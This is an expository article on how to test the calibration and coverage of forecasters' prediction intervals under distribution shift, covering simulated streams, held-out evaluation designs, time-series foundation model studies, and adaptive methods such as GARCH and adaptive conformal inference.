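# Testing forecast uncertainty with simulated distribution shifts

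## Prediction intervals, drift and the question the test asks

A forecast often includes a range as well as a single figure, such as a 90% probability that tomorrow's electricity demand will be between 4.1 and 4.9 gigawatts. The width of the range depends on the likely size of the error, which forecasters usually estimate from past errors. If conditions change and the errors grow, the old range is too narrow, and anyone who relies on it takes on more risk than the stated 90% suggests.

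Testing with simulated distribution shifts measures how well a forecaster copes when the probabilities behind the data change. The tester writes a program with known probabilities, uses it to generate a sequence of artificial data, alters the probabilities at a chosen step, and compares the forecaster's prediction intervals before and after. A major advantage of artificial data is that the tester knows when the change came and how large it was. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that nobody typically knows when a change occurred in real records.

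### Coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster issues with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The forecaster can be any procedure, whether a person, a formula or a large model. The stated probability is called the nominal level, and it is 90% in the electricity example. The simplest check on a forecaster is to compare the nominal level with coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) states that a τ% interval should cover roughly τ% of observations over time. The check needs many intervals, because one in ten 90% intervals should miss and a single miss therefore doesn't show that the forecaster is wrong.

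Two further terms come from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). Calibration is the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes; for intervals at a single nominal level, it means coverage that matches the level. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecasts, which for intervals means narrowness. It depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can measure it before any outcomes are known. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

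A forecaster can easily achieve either calibration or sharpness by giving up the other. One that puts all its probability on a single value is perfectly sharp but will nearly always be wrong. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, write that a forecaster that always gives a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated but is nearly useless. Strictly, a 90% interval that catches every outcome is miscalibrated because its coverage is too high, but this is easy to fix. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that alternates between infinitely wide intervals and empty ones. For a 90% target, it issues nine infinite intervals and one empty one in every ten steps. Its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each cycle, whatever the data, so it would pass any test of drift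 that counted only hits and misses.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round, a program draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. One can think of μ as the current state of the weather. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ and builds its interval around it, while the "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues the same long-run distribution every time. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, too small a difference to distinguish them by coverage. The average widths of their intervals were 3.29 and 4.65, respectively.

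The climatological intervals are about 41% wider, but the extra width does not fall where it would help. Under the normal distribution, they cover 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 and about 63% when μ is 2. Their overall coverage is good because it averages coverage that is too high in some places and too low in others. Pooled coverage, which is averaged over a whole test, can therefore look right while local coverage, measured in a short window of steps or at a given distance from a change, is badly off.

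For drifting data, *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (Sun, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both coverage and average width, with the width expressed as a fraction of the range of the outcomes. The interval score can also combine the two into a single penalty.

### Forecast, outcome, update

The artificial sequence in these tests is a stream, meaning that the forecaster issues each forecast before it sees the outcome. At each step, the forecaster receives any current inputs, such as the day's temperature, and issues an interval. The outcome then arrives and falls inside or outside the interval, and the forecaster updates its memory. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, express this order by allowing the interval at step *t* to depend on all earlier pairs of input and outcome and on the input at step *t*, but not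 on the outcome at step *t*. Researchers on data streams call this testing and then training, since each new data point tests the forecaster before the forecaster learns from it.

An update may refit the whole forecasting model or adjust only the interval, as adaptive conformal inference (ACI) does by widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each hit. The outcome doesn't always arrive immediately. A lender, for example, learns years later whether a borrower repaid. Sun and colleagues distinguish streams in which outcomes arrive immediately from those in which they arrive late, for only some steps, or never. Cerqueira and colleagues note that long delays make it impractical to monitor the forecaster's performance for signs of trouble.

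The running example is a stream of 1,000 steps for which a forecaster issues 90% prediction intervals. The forecaster's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. Their standard deviation is 1 for the first 500 steps and 2 for the rest.

Up to step 500, the correct 90% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.645, because a normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Its width is 3.29, the same as the ideal forecaster's in the simulation above. From step 501 onwards, the standard deviation is twice as large, so 1.645 is only 0.82 standard deviations and the unchanged interval covers about 59% of outcomes. To cover 90% again, the forecaster needs plus or minus 3.29, which doubles the interval's width to 6.58.

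The forecaster issues the interval for step 501 before any error from the new distribution is available. Unless somebody warns the forecaster of the shift, that interval will have 59% coverage whatever the method. The earliest the forecaster could respond is step 502, when it has only one error from the new distribution to work with.

### What changes, and in what shape

A distribution shift is a change in the probabilities that generate the data, and drift is such a change as it unfolds over time. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the probabilities changes. If only the distribution of the inputs X changes, the shift is called virtual drift or covariate shift. If the distribution of the outcome Y for a given X changes, it is called real drift. Other terms are used inconsistently, so it is safer to say what changed. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) collects the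 competing names, and it lists "concept shift" both for a changed relation between X and Y and for any sudden drift.

For prediction intervals, it is useful to distinguish a change in the outcome's level from a change in its spread. Strictly speaking, both are real drift, because they change the distribution of Y for a given X, but they degrade an interval in different ways. The table shows the kinds of drift for an imaginary forecaster that predicts electricity demand from temperature.

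| What changes | Example | Can the inputs reveal it before an outcome arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs only | A heatwave brings temperatures that were rare before; demand responds to temperature as it always did | Yes |
| The relation between inputs and outcome | Households buy air conditioners, and a hot day now raises demand more than it used to | No, unless the inputs happen to change as well |
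| The level | A new factory adds the same load every day, and every forecast falls short by that amount | No |
| The spread | Rooftop solar panels make demand swing with each passing cloud; forecasts stay right on average and miss by more | No |

If a shift in level or spread in the running example leaves the errors with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the old interval covers a share Φ((1.645 − *m*)/*s*) − Φ((−1.645 − *m*)/*s*) of them, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Setting *m* = 0 and *s* = 2 gives the 59%. A level shift of 3, with *m* = 3 and *s* = 1, gives about 9%.

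Low coverage can come from a change in level or a change in spread. A level shift of about 1.42 would also leave coverage at 59%, though nearly all the misses would then lie on one side. The two changes call for different responses. After a level shift of 3, the forecaster can move the centre of its interval by 3 and keep the width at 3.29. If it only widens the interval around the old centre, it needs plus or minus 4.28, a width of 8.56, to reach 90% again. Widening is the right response to an increase in spread, but after a change in level it makes the interval much wider than necessary. Spread can also fall. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the old interval contains 99.9% of outcomes and is too wide.

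The shape of a drift is separate from its kind. Cerqueira and colleagues describe any drift by the points where it starts and where it is complete. In a sudden drift the two points coincide, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a quick equipment failure among its examples. In a gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the data come from the new one more and more often. Many writers distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single distribution moves from the old state to the new through intermediate states.

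In the running example, a gradual drift would mix errors of standard deviation 1 with errors of standard deviation 2, while an incremental drift would raise the standard deviation in small steps. Halfway through, the old interval covers about 74% of outcomes under gradual drift, with the two kinds of error equally common, and about 73% under incremental drift, with the standard deviation at 1.5, so coverage hardly distinguishes the two. Both are hard to detect near the start. When one error in ten comes from the wider distribution, coverage falls only from 90% to 87%, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an early overview, warns that the first cases from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

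A recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) would not count them, because it defines drift as an unforeseeable change, and summer heat is foreseeable and so part of what the forecaster should have learned. Whether the forecaster could have anticipated the change matters more than whether it is called drift. A forecaster with a calendar and several years of data ought to widen its prediction intervals before the difficult season begins, and a tester may fairly penalize it for widening them late. A forecaster encountering that season for the first time has only its errors to go on.

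### How much warning there can be

Cerqueira and colleagues state the general rule behind the table's last column: a detector can find a change in the inputs without outcomes, but typically needs outcomes to find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Methods that watch only the inputs assume that unusual inputs are a sign of worse performance to come. The electricity forecaster shows two ways this assumption can fail. If the forecaster learned the effect of heat properly, its errors may not change during the heatwave, and an alarm would be needless. When households buy air conditioners, the errors grow even though the temperatures are ordinary.

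Widening the interval in advance makes most sense in an intermediate case. Suppose that demand has always been harder to predict on hot days. A run of hot days then makes the errors larger, even though the relation between temperature and demand has not changed. A forecaster that has learned this pattern can widen its interval for the first hot day, before the outcome is known. Warnings can also come from outside the data. Cerqueira and colleagues let testers count an early alarm as correct when an external event precedes the formal change, but they recommend no such allowance for changes that the tester injects, because those leave no trace until they start. The change in the running example is injected. The example has no inputs, only past errors, and the errors up to step 500 give no sign of the change.

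### The question in two parts

When the errors grow, do the intervals widen soon enough? And when nothing has changed, do they stay narrow?

The natural measure of whether a forecaster adapts soon enough is the adaptation lag, the number of steps from the shift until local coverage is back within a stated tolerance of the nominal level. False widening occurs when the intervals widen although nothing has changed. To detect it, the tester also runs the forecaster on a control stream, which is the same stream with the same random draws but no shift.

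Neither half is much use alone. A forecaster that issues intervals of plus or minus 3.29 from the first step of the running example has no lag, because its intervals already fit the distribution that arrives at step 501. But for the first 500 steps, those intervals are twice as wide as they need to be and cover 99.9% of outcomes. A forecaster that always issues plus or minus 1.645 has the right coverage on the control stream, but its coverage on the shifted stream stays at 59% from step 501 to the end.

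Real methods fall between these, and those that adapt faster are less steady. Gui and colleagues give the example of ACI with a fixed step size. Its threshold moves after every observation, so its coverage keeps fluctuating from one step to the next even if the distribution never changes. They distinguish two possible meanings of "90% coverage": the probability of a hit at this step given everything so far, and the average share of hits over a long run. The long-run average is easier to guarantee, but somebody who has to act on tomorrow's interval needs the probability at that step.

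### What "adversarial" means here

A tester may choose a shift because it resembles a past event, or may search within stated limits for the shift that makes the forecaster's intervals fail most. The second kind is called an adversarial shift.

The word "adversarial" is better known in machine learning from the term "adversarial example", which means a single input, such as a photograph, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) mislabels it. The correct label doesn't change, and the only harm is one wrong label. An adversarial shift changes the probabilities behind a long run of outcomes and leaves each outcome to chance. In the running example, whoever chooses the shift might delay the change to step 700, or move the mean instead of the standard deviation, but could not set the error at step 703 to 4.2. The new errors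 are also real features of the simulated world, so an interval that misses too many of them is too narrow, and a forecaster that widens its intervals in response is working correctly.

Theorists of conformal prediction, the family of methods that set interval width from the sizes of past errors, use "adversarial" in yet another sense. For Gui and colleagues, the adversarial setting makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it allows even a sequence built outcome by outcome to defeat the forecaster. The guarantees available in this setting concern long-run average coverage. They are weaker than they sound, because the trivial predictor, with its nine infinite intervals and one empty one, satisfies them on every sequence.

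## What held-out evaluation shows about drift and what it misses

Testers usually check a forecaster by held-out evaluation. They set aside part of a recorded data set, fit the forecaster to the rest, and count how many held-out outcomes fall inside its intervals. The three common ways of choosing which part to set aside can lead to very different conclusions about the same drift.

### The random split

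In a random split, the tester shuffles the steps and holds out, for example, one in five. This works if future outcomes come from the same mix of conditions as past ones. If the data drift, shuffling hides the drift by putting steps from after the shift on both sides of the split.

Suppose a tester does this with all 1,000 steps of the running example, for a forecaster that always issues intervals of the same width. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the half of the steps before the shift and 2 in the half after it, so an interval of plus or minus 2.61 covers 90% of the mixture. The held-out steps come from the same mixture, so coverage on them is also about 90%. That figure averages 99% coverage before the shift and 81% after it, and a user who relies on the forecaster from step 1,001 onwards gets 81% coverage.

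### The single chronological split

In a chronological split, the tester fits the forecaster to the early part of the data and tests it on the later part. A user would meet the data in the same order, and a fall in coverage after the cut is a sign of drift. However, the tester has to assume that the single stretch after the cut resembles the future.

Measured coverage depends heavily on where the cut is. Suppose the same fixed-width forecaster has its interval frozen at the cut. With the cut at step 250 and a test on the next 250 steps, coverage is 90%, because the shift hasn't happened yet. With the cut at step 500 and a test on the rest, coverage is 59%. With the cut at step 800, the data before the cut include 300 of the larger errors, the interval is plus or minus 2.37, and coverage is 76%. None of these figures measures how fast a forecaster adapts, because a frozen forecaster can't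 adapt.

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasters on forecasts that all started on 1 January 2026. Six were time-series foundation models, which are large models that learn from many series in advance and then forecast a new one without further training. The data came in seven groups, including weather, electricity and visits to Wikipedia pages. In 41 of the 42 combinations of foundation model and group, the 80% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes.

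The paper's conclusion is that foundation models are overconfident and classical methods cautious in every domain. The claim about classical methods is too strong, because the intervals of one such method, automatic ARIMA, covered only 72% of outcomes for weather and 74% for electricity. Testing from a single date also leaves the cause of the low coverage unclear. Five of the six foundation models did worst on Danish electricity, where the test period was the 48 hours from 1 January. Permanent overconfidence, a recent shift and an unusual public holiday could each have produced that result.

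### Forecasts from successive dates

The tester can instead forecast from one date, move the date forward, and repeat. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe such rolling tests as widely accepted best practice for changing data, but find that most evaluations of foundation models use many series and split each one at only one date. The tester can avoid retraining the model at each date by keeping the training data fixed and rolling forward only the recent history that the model receives.

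A rolling test measures coverage in each period, so it can show coverage falling and then recovering. To apply the result to the future, the tester has to assume that past shifts are representative of those to come.

Local coverage is also noisy. If a tester divides 1,000 steps into 20 windows of 50, coverage in each window has a standard error of about 4 percentage points even when the intervals are correct. A fall to 59% stands out, but a forecaster whose intervals are exactly right still has about a 39% chance of at least one window with coverage of 80% or less. A tester who doesn't know when the shift happened, and so looks for the worst window, will often mistake noise for a failure.

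### How pooling hides a failure

Even a rolling test can miss a failure if the tester averages over all the dates. Suppose that a forecaster's coverage drops to 59% after a shift and recovers after 50 steps. In the other 950 steps its intervals are about 5% too wide, which gives coverage of 91.6%. Pooled coverage over the 1,000 steps is

(50 × 59% + 950 × 91.6%) / 1,000 = 90.0%.

The forecaster misses about 100 outcomes, as a 90% forecaster should, but about 20 of those misses fall in the 50 steps after the shift, where we would expect five. If its intervals were not too wide elsewhere, pooled coverage would be 88.5%. Most testers would still pass the forecaster, because 88.5% is only about one and a half standard errors below 90% in a test of this length.

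Errors of opposite sign cancel out, as they do for the climatological forecaster. The average absolute error is about 3 points. The absolute value of an average can never exceed the average of the absolute values, so pooling can understate miscalibration but not overstate it.

A long failure is easier to see in pooled coverage. If coverage in the running example stayed at 59% from step 501 to the end, pooled coverage would be about 75%. Pooling is most misleading for forecasters that adapt, and these are the ones a tester would want to compare by how quickly they adapt.

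### One history and no true distribution

A tester can simulate the running example a thousand times to see how much the adaptation lag varies by chance, but has only one recorded history to test on. Adding more recorded series helps only partly, because a large shock affects many of them together, as the pandemic affected share prices in March 2020.

A model can also do well by luck because of which series are chosen. Roque and colleagues, whose work Meyer and colleagues cite, found that 46% of the models in a comparison could each look like the best if four suitable test sets were picked.

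The date of a shift in recorded data is usually a guess, so the adaptation lag is too. If the tester dates the shift 20 steps too late, a lag of 50 steps looks like a lag of 30. The size of the shift is also uncertain, which makes it hard to compare slow responses to large and small shifts.

Most importantly, nobody knows the true distribution behind recorded data, so the tester can only estimate an interval's coverage by counting hits. If 40 of the 50 outcomes after a suspected shift fall inside their intervals, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, even if the outcomes are independent. In the running example, however, the tester can calculate both the coverage and the correct width before seeing any outcomes.

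### Test data that the model has already seen

Foundation models make held-out evaluation harder because they may have already trained on the test data. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to pre-train or fine-tune any model. One set of Australian electricity records served as training data for the models Lag-Llama and Timer and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Data sets also change names and scales as they pass between collections, which makes overlaps hard to spot.

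Such leaks usually inflate a model's scores. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced a large collection of test series, compared the original Moirai models, whose training data overlapped with the tests, with versions retrained on separate data. The leaked data improved the scores in most cases, and the effect grew with forecast length.

A model can also learn about a test period from other series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) with passenger numbers in Madrid, in which the model was given no data for the metro. Its average error on the metro was 43% lower when its training data for buses, roads and trains extended into the test period than when that data ended before the period began.

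Meyer and colleagues then tried the same with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small model twice on almost identical data, except that the data for seven stock indices ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. They tested both models on the S&P 500, which was in neither version. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 190 points for the model trained on the other markets' crash and about 217 for the one that wasn't. Their errors were practically equal for the rest of the test period.

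This matters for drift because the advantage appeared only during the shift. A model trained on data from other markets during a crash may seem to cope well with that crash when its performance comes partly from memorization. The evidence is limited: the gap is about 12%, the informed model did better in eight of ten runs, and the experiment measured the error of point forecasts rather than the width of intervals. Meyer and colleagues say the size of the effect in full-scale models is still largely unknown.

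Testing a model only on data from after its training ensures that it has not seen the test period. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for its benchmark, TimesX, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose their January 2026 date for the same reason. However, the model may still be familiar with the kind of data. TimesFM was trained largely on Wikipedia traffic, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that TimesFM models beat Chronos models by 0.53 ranks on new Wikipedia data and by 0.09 ranks on other data. They call the effect modest and treat it as an association, since TimesFM could be better at Wikipedia traffic for some other reason.

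New data are also scarce. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only eight complete months for their monthly series. A tester who uses only new data therefore has few shifts to study, and possibly none.

### Two studies of calibration in foundation models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five foundation models and two baselines: ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each data set. The six data sets ranged from heart rates recorded every second to monthly patent counts. The paper's main measure, probabilistic calibration error, compares forecast quantiles with outcomes. A forecast's 10% quantile is the value below which 10% of outcomes are predicted to fall, and an 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. For each quantile level *q* from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 percentage points, the paper takes the absolute difference between *q*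 and the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile. The calibration error is the average of these nine differences. It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. A second measure keeps the sign, to show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide.

The foundation models' calibration error was close to or below 0.05 on every data set except patents, and their intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide. The baselines did worse, mostly because their intervals were too wide. For long forecasts, some models have to feed their own forecasts back in as if they were data, and these models became overconfident.

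Adler and colleagues forecast from every possible date in the test data, which came to 360,490 forecasts for one data set. They averaged over the dates, so the results do not isolate periods of change, and they leave distribution shift to future work. On patents, every model had a large calibration error and intervals that were too narrow. Drift over the 34 years of records could explain this, but the series could also just be hard to predict. They also tested two artificial series, one of pure noise and one that moved slowly from step to step. The foundation models were well calibrated on both, but neither series contained a shift.

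*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is a larger study, with 14 models and 55 data set configurations from GIFT-Eval. The models include several from the Moirai family, so leaked data may have improved some of the results. The study calculates the same calibration error in three ways: pooled over everything, separately for each number of steps ahead, and separately for different values of the model's own forecast. Separating by number of steps ahead raised the error by 40% on average. Pooled errors ranged from 0.048 to 0.147, and the 80% intervals of the worst model, Sundial, covered only 40% of outcomes.

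Breaking the results down by forecast value exposed further failures. When one of the Moirai models predicted a peak in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The error had the opposite sign when the model predicted low pollution, so the two errors largely cancelled out in the overall figures.

The study then tested corrections to the models' probabilities that did not require retraining. A correction learned from the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error in later ones by 37%, while a correction learned from randomly chosen forecasts reduced it by 67%. Neither study measures drift more directly than this. The difference suggests that the models' miscalibration changes over time, but the random choice could have an advantage even without any change, because neighbouring forecasts resemble each other. The study does not align its results by distance from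 a shift, so they do not show when coverage fell or how long it took to recover.

The paper proves that a single correction moves coverage in the same direction for every group of forecasts, so it can't fix a model whose intervals are too wide for some groups and too narrow for others. The proof groups forecasts by the number of steps ahead, but the same argument applies to calm and disturbed periods. To get coverage right in both, a forecaster has to adjust its intervals as conditions change.

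The held-out results also conflict. Adler and colleagues found no general overconfidence, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi found intervals that were too narrow almost everywhere, although both tested models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families. The studies used different data sets, and one averaged over many dates while the other used a single date. A control stream would show whether the intervals are too narrow even when the data distribution doesn't change.

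### Benchmarks built to include a shift

Well before these studies, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used altered data to test models that classify images, texts and online advertisements. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In the advertising data, they replaced entries at random, with a probability they could raise step by step. The quality of the models' probabilities fell as the shift grew, with every method tested, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. On the advertisements, a standard correction fitted to unshifted data made the probabilities worse.

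These tests used shifts of a controlled size, which is one advantage of simulation. But the models did not receive outcomes one at a time and had no chance to adapt, so the results measure how badly calibration fails and not how long the failure lasts.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses real changes in weather, translation and traffic data. In the weather task, models trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates up to April 2019 predicted temperatures in snowy and polar climates from May to July. The best baseline's typical error rose from 1.5 to 2.4 degrees. Season and climate changed together, so their separate contributions to the increase can't be determined.

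The benchmark's scoring also doesn't test whether intervals are the right width. It replaces a model's predictions with the true values, starting with those the model is least sure of, and records how quickly the total error falls. Only the order of the uncertainties matters, so a model could halve the width of every interval and get the same score.

Later work came closer to testing the widths directly. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposed three more measures for the weather data, including the ratio of actual error to predicted spread. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) checked the interval coverage of five common methods on real shifted data, but noted that how to quantify the size of such shifts is "far from obvious". More recent tests, such as Noise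 Titration and a simulation study of TimesFM-3, use artificial data instead.

### What recorded data do better

Recorded data contain patterns that a tester might not think to simulate. A death or an election can multiply the traffic to a Wikipedia page overnight, and traffic to related pages may jump too. On two of the three Wikipedia groups in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, an automatic classical method called AutoETS broke down, and its predictions included negative numbers of visits. Its point forecasts were poor but not absurd, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A simulation with independent normal errors probably would not have revealed it either.

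Real shifts are also messier than simulated ones. A pandemic can change the level, the spread and the inputs within a few weeks, and those changes can then partly reverse. A tester who simulates one change at a time learns more about the effect of each, but may never try the combination that occurs in practice.

Recorded data can also show how often shifts happen. If a forecaster needs 50 steps to adapt and shifts come once in 10,000 steps, its intervals are out of date 0.5% of the time, and it would hardly be worth widening all its other intervals to protect against that. If shifts come every 200 steps, its intervals are out of date a quarter of the time. A user can't learn from a simulation which case applies, because the tester decides how many shifts it contains.

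The table compares the three held-out designs with a simulated stream.

| Question | Random split | Single chronological split | Successive dates | Simulated stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is coverage right on average over the recorded period? | Yes | Only for the part after the cut | Yes | No |
| Do intervals fitted to the past still work later? | No | Yes, for one cut | Yes, for many cuts | Yes, for the shifts that the tester programs |
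| How long does coverage stay low after a shift? | No | No, if the forecaster is frozen | Roughly, if the shift is large and its date is clear | Yes |
| How wide should the interval have been? | No | No | No | Yes |
| How much of the result is luck? | Only luck in the choice of steps | No | Partly, if the record contains many separate shifts | Yes, by repeating the simulation |
| How often do real shifts happen, and how large are they? | No | No | Roughly, if the record is long | No |

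## How forecasters widen their intervals and how fast they can

A simulated stream shows how many steps a forecaster took to recover from a shift. Whether 20 steps, for example, is a good result depends on how the forecaster widens its intervals and how quickly any forecaster could have widened them without advance warning.

To compare methods on the running example, we count a forecaster as recovered once its coverage returns to 85%, within 5 percentage points of the nominal level. After the standard deviation doubles, 85% coverage requires an interval of plus or minus 2.88. Unless stated otherwise, the recovery times below come from calculations that replace each random error with its average effect, so a single run could recover faster or slower.

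### Refitting on a recent window

The simplest way to adapt is to use only recent errors. At each step the forecaster drops the oldest error from its window, adds the newest, and makes the interval just wide enough to contain 90% of the errors in the window.

Suppose the window holds 100 errors. Fifty steps after the shift, half of them come from the new distribution. This is the same mixture as in the random split, so coverage is again 81%. Coverage reaches 85% after 66 steps. This time is proportional to the window's length, so it is 33 steps for a window of 50 errors and about 820 for a window of 1,250.

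Short windows make the intervals unsteady. Even without a shift, the coverage of an interval based on 100 errors has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and with 50 errors it is about 4. The user has to choose a window length without knowing how often shifts will occur.

### Modelling the variance

A forecaster can instead keep a running estimate of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and update it after every error. Economists often use a model called GARCH(1,1), in which

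variance today = ω + τ × (yesterday's error)² + β × (yesterday's variance).

Forecasters fit the coefficients ω, τ and β to past data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, used GARCH to forecast the volatility of share prices and refitted the coefficients each day on the last 1,250 trading days. The model still reacts quickly despite the long window, because yesterday's error directly affects today's variance.

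GARCH intervals can still stop widening too soon after a permanent shift. With ω = 0.05, τ = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the long-run variance is 1 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Ten steps after the standard deviation doubles, the model's variance has risen to about 2.6 and coverage to about 82%. The variance then levels off at 3 instead of the correct 4, because the constant ω and the other coefficients still reflect the calm period. Coverage stays just under 85% until refitting changes the coefficients.

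Leaving out the constant avoids this. If the new variance is 6% of the latest squared error plus 94% of the old variance, the estimate has no fixed level to return to, and coverage reaches 85% after 19 steps. However, the interval's width fluctuates by about 12% even when the errors don't change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The past errors that conformal prediction uses to set its widths are called calibration errors. A 90% interval leaves out the largest 10% of them. ACI, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in the same 2021 paper, adjusts that 10% after every outcome:

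a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − miss(t)).

Here *a* is the target miss rate, 0.1 for a 90% interval. The working level *a(t)* is the share of calibration errors that the interval at step *t* leaves out. *miss(t)* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if inside, and the user chooses the step size *g*. With *g* = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only when about one outcome in ten falls outside the interval.

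Now suppose the calibration errors all come from before the shift and stay fixed. To cover 90% of the new errors, the interval has to be plus or minus 3.29. Only about one in 1,000 of the old errors was larger than that, so the working level has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.001.

Just after the shift, 41% of outcomes fall outside the interval, and the level falls by an average of *g* × (0.41 − 0.1), or 0.31*g*, per step. At that pace, a fall of 0.099 would take 64 steps with *g* = 0.005 and 7 steps with *g* = 0.05. These are lower bounds on the average number of steps, because misses become rarer as the interval widens, which slows the fall. Allowing for this slowdown, coverage reaches 85% after about 102 steps with *g* = 0.005 and about 10 with *g* = 0.05.

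Each miss above the expected one in ten lowers the level by *g*, so a fall of 0.099 takes about 20 extra misses when *g* = 0.005 and about 2 when *g* = 0.05, however the misses are spread over time.

A working level of 0.001 also needs a lot of data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) sets out the usual form of conformal prediction, which ranks the new outcome's error together with the past errors. With *n* past errors, the interval is finite only if the level is at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a level of 0.001 requires at least 999 past errors. The running example has 500 before the shift, so the forecaster would have to issue an infinitely wide interval at any level below about 0.002.

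The 2021 paper uses a simpler rule that ranks only the past errors. Under this rule, the interval stays finite until the level drops below 0, but the level still cannot settle at 0.001. With *g* = 0.005, one miss takes it from 0.001 to −0.0035, and the next seven intervals are infinite. With *g* = 0.05, one miss makes the next nine intervals infinite. ACI would then reach its 90% coverage partly by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and useless infinite ones.

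Two methods are commonly used to avoid this. One is to keep updating the calibration errors, so that the required level drifts back towards 0.1 as large errors enter the window. The 2023 paper recommends this and calls fixed calibration errors "clearly problematic" under distribution shift. The other is to adjust the half-width of the interval directly, adding a fixed step size times (miss − *a*) at each step. The intervals can't become infinite and the forecaster doesn't need to store past errors, but the user has to choose a step size in the units of the outcome. With a step size of 0.05, going from 1.645 to 3.29 takes at least 106 steps on average. A step size of 0.5 cuts this to 11, but each miss then adds 0.45 to each side of the interval.

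Large step sizes also make coverage vary more on the control stream. If nothing changes and there are many calibration errors, the standard deviation of ACI's coverage from step to step is about 1.5 percentage points with *g* = 0.005 and nearly 5 with *g* = 0.05. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it kept the levels fairly stable and still adapted to the shifts in their data.

### What ACI guarantees

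ACI's best-known property is its guarantee of long-run coverage on any sequence of outcomes. The proof is short. If the working level falls below 0, the interval is infinite, the next outcome must be a hit, and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the interval is empty, the next outcome must be a miss, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −*g* and 1 + *g*. Since every miss or hit moves the level by a known amount, the number of misses can't stray far from 10% without pushing the level out of this range. After *T* steps,

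|share of misses − a| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT),

where *a(1)* is the starting level.

For 1,000 steps and a starting level of 0.1, the gap can be at most 0.905/5 = 0.181 with *g* = 0.005 and 0.95/50 = 0.019 with *g* = 0.05. The first limit is very loose, since a forecaster that never adapted in the running example would have a gap of about 0.155 and still satisfy it.

The limit of 0.019 is much tighter, but it still applies only to the average over all 1,000 steps, so it can't be used to judge the 50 steps after a shift. Gibbs and Candès argue that no one could do much better without assumptions about the starting level, because the best level could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

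### Several step sizes, and every sub-period

The best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, which the user doesn't know. DtACI, the method in the 2023 paper, therefore runs several copies of ACI at once, each with its own step size. After each outcome, it finds the level at which the interval would only just have contained that outcome. It penalizes each copy according to how far its level was from this one, and reduces the weights of the copies with the largest penalties. It then picks one copy at random to supply the next interval, with probability proportional to its weight.

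After a long calm period, the copy with the smallest step size will probably have most of the weight, which slows adaptation if the data suddenly change. DtACI discounts old losses and gives every copy a small share of the total weight at each step, so copies with larger step sizes can quickly take over. An earlier method, AgACI, gives old and recent performance similar importance, so Gibbs and Candès expect it to adapt more slowly after an abrupt shift. DtACI still can't recover faster than its fastest copy, and it needs a few outcomes to identify that copy.

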